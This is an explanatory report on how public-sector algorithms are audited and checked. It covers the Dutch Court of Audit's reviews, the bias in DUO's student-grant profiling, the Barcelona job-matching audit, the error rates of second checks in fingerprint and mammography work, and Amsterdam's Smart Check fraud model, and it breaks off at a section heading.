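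The government has since drawn on the Court's framework to develop a common one. Yet in October 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the central government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment, and only 5 per cent appeared in the public register of algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

In May 2026 the Court audited the police again, examining iTrechter, which searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns of suspected criminal behaviour. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks and finds most of them well or partly controlled. A public prosecutor must approve each search profile, and a profile expires after a year at most. Again the police had not done a privacy impact assessment, and this time the Court stated that the law required one. The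 motorway team that the auditors studied did not record what followed from the alerts, so nobody could work out how many alerts officers acted on or how many of those led to anything. The same month, in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), the Court called for improvements to the algorithm that customs uses for export checks.

### Measuring unequal treatment of students

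An audit of the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays student grants, went further and measured how a system treated different groups. Dutch students could claim an extra grant for living away from their parents, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. The profile scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. In an example from Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), an 18-year-old vocational student living round the corner from their parents came under suspicion sooner than a 22-year-old at a university across the country. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance.

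None of the three factors mentions ethnic origin. Reporters found the first sign of trouble, as Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background* describes. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students with a migration background were involved in 98 per cent of the court cases over reclaimed grants, and that students won one case in four. These figures were alarming but inconclusive, because court cases include only students whom DUO had accused and who chose to fight.

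The consultancy PwC then confirmed that DUO had discriminated indirectly, meaning that neutral-looking criteria had put one group at a disadvantage. But DUO held no data on its students' origins, so the early estimates relied on surnames and guesswork. According to Erasmus Magazine, the national statistics office later shared data on migration background with Algorithm Audit, a foundation that advises on the use of algorithms. The foundation used data on more than 250,000 students to compare how often the profile labelled each group high-risk, whether or not a home visit followed. Students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely to get that label as students of Dutch descent, partly because they tend to live nearer their parents. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told parliament that the bias was even more pronounced than he had thought.

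Few agencies can rely on a statistics office for such data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) therefore also tested a tool that looks for clusters of people whom a system treats differently, without using information about their origins. On the DUO data, the tool found the disparities that the auditors already knew about, which is encouraging, though the answer was known in advance. The paper presents the tool's results as a starting point for human experts, who still have to judge whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

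DUO's staff had added to the bias. When choosing whom to visit, they treated students in shared student houses, where students with a migration background are less likely to live, as less suspicious, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). An audit of the risk score alone would have missed this. DUO had never properly justified its criteria, and Dijkgraaf called it worrying that nobody had evaluated the process for so long.

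He had scrapped the risk profile soon after the news reports and told DUO to check students at random. The government apologised in March 2024. The data protection authority later ruled that DUO had breached the GDPR by distinguishing between students without an objective justification. In April, Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024) reported demands for compensation, which the government later agreed to pay.

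Rotterdam gave welfare recipients a risk score for fraud. In 2021 the city's own audit office warned that the model might be using gender and residential area, according to Compact. A member of parliament asked questions about local governments' algorithms, but the interior minister decided against a national investigation, partly because municipalities are responsible for investigating their own systems. Journalists later tested the model themselves. The audit office could identify suspicious inputs, but finding out how those inputs affect people requires running the model on cases that differ only in those inputs. A later section examines Amsterdam's pilot of its own fraud model.

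### Five years of job applications in Barcelona

Barcelona's city employment service, Barcelona Activa, let outsiders study real decisions over a much longer period. *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026 by Gemma Galdón-Clavell of the audit firm Eticas, analyses about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy. The service's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send employers a shortlist. Barcelona Activa provided the data and cooperated throughout, and a European Union research project paid for the study.

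| Stage | What happens | What the auditors could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer describes the job | The service had no protocol for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes the vacancy | Nobody compared analysts' decisions |
| 3. Search terms | The analyst chooses filters and keywords | No record of the choices existed |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks candidates | The vendor kept its method secret |
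| 5. Results | The platform returns profiles | Pay and sector of the matched vacancies, but not who had been left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst selects candidates | Shortlisting rates by sex, age, education, origin and pay |
| 7. Hiring | The employer interviews and decides | Employers did not systematically report results |

The service's overall results looked fair. Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those recorded as hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is less reliable than it appears because employers did not report back systematically.

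The results changed when the auditors split the data by pay and working hours. They divided each group's shortlisting rate by that of the most successful group and treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. That threshold comes from American employment guidelines and has no legal force in Spain. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs, the rates were 9.00 and 11.87 per cent, a ratio of 0.758. In part-time and low-paid work, women and men did about equally well. The vacancies matched with women's profiles also had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched with men's, and this gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

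People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's labour force, but none appeared in the records. The auditors could not tell whether they had never registered, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them when preparing the dataset.

These numbers show unequal outcomes but not their cause. The data did not cover qualifications, skills or experience, and 24 per cent of records did not state the candidate's sex. A gap could come from the mix of candidates, the platform or the analysts. An agency can still use such findings to decide where to look. Here, the obvious first step is to record the search terms, which takes little effort and would let a later auditor separate the effect of an analyst's choices from that of the software.

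### What an inspector needs

The other conditions depend on access, and source code is only part of what auditors need. The Court of Audit could usually see the models and follow roughly how they worked. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that auditors also need documentation, logs and traceable data. For DUO, the decisive material was held by the statistics office, outside the system. Barcelona could hand over five years of decisions but not the matching method, because it had never obtained that from the vendor. Inspectors without a legal right of access may wait a long time for even basic documents. When the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms, eight missed the legal deadline for a decision.

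Funding conditions can narrow an audit even when the auditor is honest. The Barcelona audit's European funding restricted it to bias, so the auditors noted possible problems with privacy and governance but did not assess them. They also did not separately test whether the system was reliable. The Court of Audit, by contrast, chose its own subjects and asked about everything in its framework. The Dutch data protection authority has criticised agencies for hiring private firms to investigate their own violations, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). A commissioned report can still be damning, as PwC's report on DUO was, but an agency that selects the investigator and writes the question can leave out subjects that might embarrass it.

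Publishing an audit along with the agencies' replies lets outsiders see when an agency responds weakly. The Court sent its 2022 report to both houses of parliament on the day it came out and posted the agencies' replies on its website. Anyone could read that the police disagreed, and members of parliament asked about it.

Most inspectors, however, can't stop a system. The Court of Audit makes recommendations, but ministers decide whether to follow them. Oxrec, the Dutch probation service's risk tool, stayed in use despite a warning. In 2020 researchers told the justice ministry that the tool's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling, but the ministry took the view that neighbourhood and income were scientifically relevant. In February 2026 DutchNews.nl (2026) reported errors in the tool. An official could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received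 longer sentences, though she thought this very unlikely.

Not every auditor should necessarily have the power to stop an algorithm. The Algemene Rekenkamer warns that stopping one has drawbacks too. Without the childcare model, the benefits department needed more people to check applications. The Social Insurance Bank had piloted a tool for spotting misuse of personal care budgets, with promising results. The minister halted it because a national version needed a change in the law, and municipalities lost a source of warnings. When a system that can take away someone's income or liberty has a serious fault, there is a good case for letting a regulator suspend its use until the agency has fixed the fault. EU law gives some authorities such powers, which a later section describes. An audit office could have the more modest power to require a minister to publish reasons for continuing to use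 a system.

### Late audits and false assurance

Critics can argue that these audits came too late. DUO's profile ran for more than ten years before anyone measured its effects, and the childcare model ran for seven. The Barcelona records end in 2022, four years before the results appeared. Verma and colleagues note that an audit after launch can delay remedies while the harm spreads. The Court of Audit left out pilots, which had the same drawback, since faults are cheapest to find during a pilot.

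A clean audit can also do harm by ending the search for problems, as Australia's Ombudsman unintentionally did for Robodebt. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Applied and Filtered* cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5 per cent had posted an audit report. Of the posted audits, 96 per cent reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results may also have chosen not to post them. The law also requires an audit of the tool rather than the whole hiring process. In Barcelona, an audit limited to overall hiring rates would have found nothing wrong.

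Galdón-Clavell responds by proposing continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits, because a single audit can catch a system at an unrepresentative moment. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall rates halved over the same period, from about 18 to 9 per cent, but the gap also shrank relative to those rates. An auditor would have reported a serious problem in 2017 and a small one in 2022, although the records document no deliberate fix. Eticas sells audits and would benefit from more demand for evaluation, but its data support the point. Under the proposal, the agency would be responsible for the monitoring, with support from outside evaluators, so someone independent would still have to check that it was looking for the right things.

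The Dutch Employee Insurance Agency (UWV) compares its model's results with a random sample. Since 2022 it has used the model to flag unemployment claims from people who may have lost their jobs through their own fault, for instance by resigning. The model selects 70 per cent of the files the agency investigates, and the other 30 per cent are drawn at random. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW*, published by the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) in May 2025, reports that investigators found such fault in 17 per cent of the flagged files and 5.5 per cent of the random ones. The model is about three times as good as random selection at finding these cases, and the comparison will let the agency notice if that changes. For about five out of six people the model flagged, the investigation found no such fault.

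The random files could also reveal unequal treatment, if the agency knows which groups the people in them belong to. UWV tests for indirect discrimination by age and sex, but not yet by race or nationality. It has started a pilot with the statistics office and a government research bureau to find out how to test for those. Unlike most agencies, UWV does not tell investigators whether a file came from the model or the random draw, so that they judge both in the same way.

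## How well a second expert check works: fingerprints and breast screening

Hiding where a file came from, as the Dutch employee insurance agency does, is worthwhile if people who know an earlier answer tend to repeat it. Fingerprint laboratories and breast screening clinics have long used second checkers, and researchers have measured how often two experts make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of agreement

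Suppose a computer proposes matches between faces and two officials check each one. Each official wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false matches and misses 10 per cent of true ones. The police may act only if both confirm, as EU law requires for some biometric matches. If the officials' errors are independent, both confirm 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of false matches. But both confirm only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of true matches, so the pair misses 19 per cent of them, almost twice as many as one official would.

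Errors are seldom fully independent. Let p be each checker's chance of an error and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checkers always fail on the same cases. The chance that both err on a case is then

p² + r × p(1 − p)

This follows from the definition of correlation. For a yes-or-no event such as an error, the variance is p(1 − p), and the covariance is the chance that both err minus p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

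| Correlation of errors (r) | Pair confirms a false match | Pair misses a true match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% |

If the correlation between the two officials' errors is 0.5, paying for a second official only about halves the agency's wrong confirmations. Even a correlation of 0.1 leads to nearly three times as many wrong confirmations as independent errors would. Blinding can remove the correlation that comes from knowing the other checker's answer, but not the correlation that comes from cases that mislead both checkers.

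### The fingerprint on the Madrid bag

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how an FBI computer searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was fourth on the list. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, concluded that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the match, and the unit chief, Michael Wieners, reviewed their work and agreed.

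The Spanish police laboratory reported a negative result on 13 April. Two days later the FBI's examiners declared themselves "absolutely confident", without having asked the laboratory for its reasons. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed outside expert, confirmed the match on 19 May. That same day, when Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print.

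Daoud's prints were not in the American database, so the search could return only lookalikes, and among so many millions of people a lookalike can be very close. Ten points where a ridge ends or splits were arranged in much the same way on both men's fingers. Some members of a panel that the FBI convened blamed the error on too much trust in the search program. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General was not persuaded, since most searches end without a match and Green had run at least seven other searches in this case without declaring one. It found that the program made the error more likely by picking, out of millions of people, one who was unusually hard to rule out. A face recognition search of a large database creates the same hazard.

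After finding ten similarities, Green began to interpret the murky print by looking at Mayfield's clear one, and he saw further features that were not there. He and his colleagues also relied on details as small as pores, which can look different in two prints from the same finger. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield at all. They explained this as a separate touch, perhaps by someone else, although the ridges continued across the gap. Under the FBI's own rule, a single difference excludes a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it, and in this case the examiners offered several explanations.

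The Inspector General's investigators did not find enough evidence to conclude that the second check failed because Massey knew Green's answer. Colleagues described Massey as someone who made up his own mind, and he had waited to see the original inked prints. But he declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning, so there was little evidence for the investigators to find. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. He also told the investigators that he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

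The investigators gave weight to the fact that Moses made the same mistake even though he had no FBI colleagues to please. I find this only half convincing. Moses was independent of the FBI, but the court had appointed him to review an identification the FBI had already made, so his check was not blind. He may have erred because anybody would have misread the prints, or because he too expected a match.

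Knowledge of Mayfield's background did some harm after the match was made. The examiners did not know at the time of the match that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist, but they knew both by the time the Spanish objected. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from washing machine advertisements.

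### What 169 examiners got wrong

After the Mayfield error, an FBI committee called for a proper test of examiners. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) reported the results in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs, of which 520 came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. The researchers chose the non-matching pairs from difficult results of searches covering 580 million fingers, so the test included the kind of lookalike that had misled Green.

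Examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1 per cent. No two examiners made the same error. In one case, one of 30 examiners declared a match and 24 correctly ruled one out, so a second examiner would probably have objected. Ulery and colleagues conclude that blind verification should be highly effective against this kind of error.

Wrong exclusions were far more common. Examiners excluded 7.5 per cent of the true matches they compared, and 85 per cent of examiners did so at least once. They also tended to get the same prints wrong. For example, 15 of the 18 examiners who compared one distorted print got it wrong. If a laboratory had picked two of those 18 at random, both would have been wrong about 69 per cent of the time.

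Examiners in the study wrongly excluded 5.3 per cent of matching pairs, counting prints they set aside as unusable in the total. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude 0.3 per cent of pairs, but the researchers estimated 0.85 per cent. The formula then gives a correlation, r, of about 0.11 for examiners who worked separately and never saw each other's answers. A second examiner would still have caught roughly five in six wrong exclusions. Most laboratories do not check exclusions, partly because there are so many.

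A second look by the same person is less useful. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later, without telling them they had already judged the same pairs of prints. The examiners repeated 30 per cent of their wrong exclusions, but none of the four false matches included in the retest.

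Six false matches are too few to show how often two examiners would make the same one, and the participants knew they were being tested. The low error rate can also mislead when true matches are rare. In the study, 59 per cent of the comparisons were true matches, and 99.8 per cent of declared matches were right. If only one comparison in 100 were a true match, about 81 per cent of declared matches would be right at the same error rates. If the true source is missing from the database, as Daoud was, every declared match is wrong. A newer study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), tested examiners on prints proposed by the FBI's current search system. It involved 156 examiners with 100 pairs each, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026), and the false match rate was 0.29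 per cent.

### One radiologist or two

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend having two radiologists read each screening mammogram, a breast X-ray. But breast radiologists are scarce, and most of the images they read are normal. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which images need two readers.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

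Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They focused on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings. These include cancers the radiologists missed and cancers that grew later.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
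| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44.2 per cent.

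The researchers decided in advance that the AI would pass if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20 per cent higher than the control group's. The measured rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The AI passed narrowly, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presented the 12 per cent as a real reduction, which goes further than the data allow. The evidence that AI helped find more cancers at screening is stronger, although screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm.

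*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was not yet statistically significant, but the results were enough to show that detection had not fallen.

MASAI changed both the number of readers and what they saw on the screen, so nobody can tell which change produced the gain. It does show that a second reader for every case is not always the best use of scarce experts. In the control group, two radiologists together still missed about 26 per cent of the cancers. If their misses had been independent, each alone would have had to miss about half. More probably, both failed on the same difficult images, or the tumour was not yet visible.

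### Checking a machine's answer

The radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's score, which exposed them to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how strong that bias can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. This is compatible with MASAI's good results, because if the software is usually right, readers who follow it do well on average. But they do badly when it is wrong, which is when the human check is needed.

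Officials may be as likely to defer to a person as to a machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. In one of the experiments with members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary. Survey participants have no caseload or targets, so the experiments may understate how much officials defer at work. But the result fits the case of Wieners, who trusted two colleagues rather than a computer. Hiding the AI's output from a second checker would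 leave much of the problem in place if the checker could still see the first official's decision.

Many officials who match faces are not good at it. White and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a similar test, and length of service made no difference. By the formula, two such officers would both accept a wrong photograph 2 per cent of the time if their errors were independent and 8 per cent if r were 0.5.

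In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested a task that police and passport offices now face. Software searched a large database of passport photographs and listed candidates, and people had to decide which of them, if any, was the right person. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software daily did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. For this task, choosing and training the checkers may matter more than adding another checker.

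### AI as the second checker

An AI can also take the place of the second person. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the same women's mammograms were read in several ways. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The trial also tested AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists, which did better than two radiologists alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that a high enough AI score sent a mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

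An AI is useful as a second reader if its errors differ from the radiologists'. Data from Norway's screening programme suggest that they partly do. Two versions of the software used there gave the top score to about 45 per cent of the cancers that the human readers had not flagged and that surfaced before the next screening. More than half did not get the top score from either version, although some of those will not have been visible at the time.

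A second run of the same model is a much weaker check. In Yorke's test with parliamentary questions, each set-up of GPT-4o disagreed with the human coders on about 30 per cent of questions. If those errors had been independent, all eight set-ups would have erred together on fewer than one question in 10,000, but they shared the same non-matching label on about one in six. An agency that kept only the answers on which all the set-ups agreed would have raised the default set-up's accuracy from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, but only by dropping the hard questions, without correcting any labels.

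Software can also weaken a human check by controlling what people see. Under the default set-up, the review rule that Yorke tested flagged 36 per cent of outputs for review, and the unflagged outputs were 83.6 per cent accurate. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged almost nothing, and the unflagged outputs were 68.7 per cent accurate, practically the same as with no rule. One likely reason is that the software read the score before the model had given its final answer. Even excellent reviewers would have made almost no difference in that set-up, because they would have seen hardly any of the errors.

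Breast screening has the same dependence. In the Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist instead of two would have read the scans for the other cancers. A software update can therefore change which patients get a second reader, even if nobody intended that change.

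### Where nobody learns the truth

Screening programmes find out fairly soon whether they were right. A biopsy shows whether most suspected cancers are real, and doctors eventually diagnose many of the cancers that the readers missed. In the fingerprint studies, the researchers knew whose finger had made each print. Welfare agencies and courts often have no such answer to check against. If two officials accuse a claimant of hiding income and the claimant does not appeal, the decision stays on file as correct. Michigan's 44,000 false fraud findings all appeared correct until the state reopened them. Even in Mayfield's case, the error was discovered only because Spanish police happened to find the right man.

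Checkers can agree and still be wrong, but agencies are tempted to measure agreement instead of accuracy. On the distorted print that misled 15 of 18 examiners, most examiners agreed on the wrong answer. To measure accuracy, an agency could randomly assign files to one checker or two, then thoroughly investigate a sample from each group, using payslips, interviews and an independent lawyer. This works where evidence of the facts exists. It works less well for predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, because no one can observe what a detained defendant would have done.

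Screening also uses the second reader for a different purpose, largely to miss fewer cancers, so one reader's suspicion can be enough to keep a case open. In Germany, two radiologists read mammograms independently and may take a case to a consensus conference or arbitration, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If either of the officials at the start of this section could raise the alarm alone, misses would fall from 10 to 1 per cent, but false alarms would rise from 5 to nearly 10 per cent. That increase is tolerable when an alarm leads to another X-ray but not when it stops someone's income, which is why double verification requires both people to agree. MASAI's success with fewer second readers therefore doesn't justify dropping a second official before a sanction.

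### Working rules for a second check

The checks should be blind wherever possible. At the FBI, a supervisor now picks a blind verifier from a different team, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The verifier gets one unmarked photograph instead of the search program's screen images, which would reveal that the computer had proposed a match. The laboratory also blind-checks some exclusions and inconclusive results, so verifiers can't assume every file is a match. Examiners told investigators they could not guess the first answer. Because blind checks take time, the FBI reserves them mainly for cases that rest on a single print, where an error is most dangerous. A welfare agency could similarly reserve them for fraud findings. The first official should write down what the evidence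 shows before seeing the AI's output, just as FBI examiners must now document the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

Planted test cases show whether people are checking. The FBI considered mixing decoy prints into the work but found them difficult and slow to make. A benefits office can more easily use old files in which an appeal or a full investigation established the facts. Staff can remove the names and put these files into the queue with a wrong flag attached, provided that no decision on them can affect a real claimant. If officials handle 60 planted false flags and confirm none, the agency can be about 95 per cent sure that their rate of wrong confirmations is below 5 per cent. If they confirm most of them, the check is failing and the agency has an urgent problem.

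Managers also need to know how long each check takes. Early in his career, Massey compared inked fingerprint cards at about 60 decisions an hour, and Wieners, who had done the same job, called errors "very commonplace". That work was simpler than examining a crime-scene print, but the time allowed for each check matters for benefit files too. An official who must clear 200 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two and a quarter minutes for each, too little to read a payslip and telephone an employer. The agency should time a few carefully done cases to work out the minimum a check needs, then set the caseload to fit.

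Offices should record every disagreement, including those the two officials settle between themselves. The FBI did not require this until the investigators raised it in their follow-up review. The records help defendants and claimants, and they also show whether the second check has any effect. Two independent officials with the error rates used above would disagree on 9.5 per cent of false matches and 18 per cent of true ones. If an office reports almost no disagreements, its cases may be very easy, but more likely the second official is copying the first.

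When two checkers disagree, a third who knows neither answer should examine the case. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General had recommended something similar because it feared one examiner might talk the other into agreeing. The FBI still has the two examiners exchange notes and discuss the case first, and passes unresolved disputes to managers, but it now blind-checks any identification that results from a dispute. If the third checker is as accurate and independent as the others, wrong confirmations rise from 0.25 to 0.7 per cent, while misses fall from 19 to 2.8 per cent. That is a good trade-off for most benefit decisions. Before an arrest, an agency might reasonably let any disagreement stop the action and accept the extra misses.

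## Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare fraud model

Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was a machine-learning model that Amsterdam built to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applications in 2023 and dropped it that November. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code through a public records request and designed its own tests. The city ran these tests and returned the totals, because privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' data.

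Before Smart Check, a caseworker read every application and sent suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, which may delay the benefit. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". The city wanted Smart Check to select applications for investigation in the caseworker's place, send fewer people to the investigators and catch a larger share of faulty applications. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance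 Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the system, explains that one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and an income department employee made the decision. This process involved more people than double verification requires, but the first check was not blind, because the files arrived with the model's flag. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to counter automation bias. Applications without a flag went straight to the income department, whose staff could still refer them for investigation.

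### Fifteen data points and 3,400 old investigations

The model used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. The Fraud Scorecard, an older tool the city had used, explicitly included gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood. Leaving such facts out is rarely enough, as the risk profile of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, showed. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that a model can infer nationality from postcodes.

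Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate scoring curve for each piece of information about an applicant by making many small corrections to its earlier mistakes. It adds up the curves' contributions and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. An official can therefore see how much an applicant's address history or savings added to the score. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

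The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which had known weaknesses as training data. They covered only people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose lab the city consulted, pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn those mistakes as a pattern. The city also admitted that staff had to use subjective judgement to label cases "investigation-worthy". Finally, more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, and this difference mattered a great deal when the model was used on ordinary applications.

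### How the city measured a wrongful flag

The city tested whether the model treated people of different sexes, ages, nationalities and migration backgrounds equally, which required it to define "equally". Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first version of the model, which are enough to calculate what happened to every 1,000 applicants in two of the groups.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
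|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Faulty but not flagged | 261 | 243 |
| Sound and not flagged | 393 | 226 |
| **Measure** | | |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. Amsterdam chose the second, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the fourth because that one measures efficiency and overlooks the wider effect on vulnerable groups. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the city focused on the third measure for another model, which selected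 addresses to investigate, also because investigations burden citizens.

An agency can calculate the second measure, which the city chose for Smart Check, from the flagged files alone, whereas the third requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were sound. But the second measure can understate a disparity. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the third, a non-Dutch person with a sound application was 70 per cent more likely to be flagged. The results differ because faulty applications made up 60 per cent of the non-Dutch group in these data and 47 per cent of the Dutch group, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. Even if the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to the Dutch level of 137 per 1,000, the model would still have flagged 34 per cent of sound non-Dutch applications, against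 26 per cent of sound Dutch ones. Nearly all ordinary applications are sound, so among them the two measures give almost the same result.

No correction could have removed bias on every measure. Suppose a model flags 30 per cent of sound applications and 50 per cent of faulty ones in both groups. If 47 per cent of one group's applications are faulty and 60 per cent of the other's, about 40 per cent of the flags in the first group will be wrong but only 29 per cent in the second. When a poor model treats the same group worse on several measures, a better model can improve them together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it argues that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. In Amsterdam, however, reducing one bias did increase another. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already less likely to be wrong, and flagging fewer of them widened that gap.

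### What the first model did and how reweighting changed it

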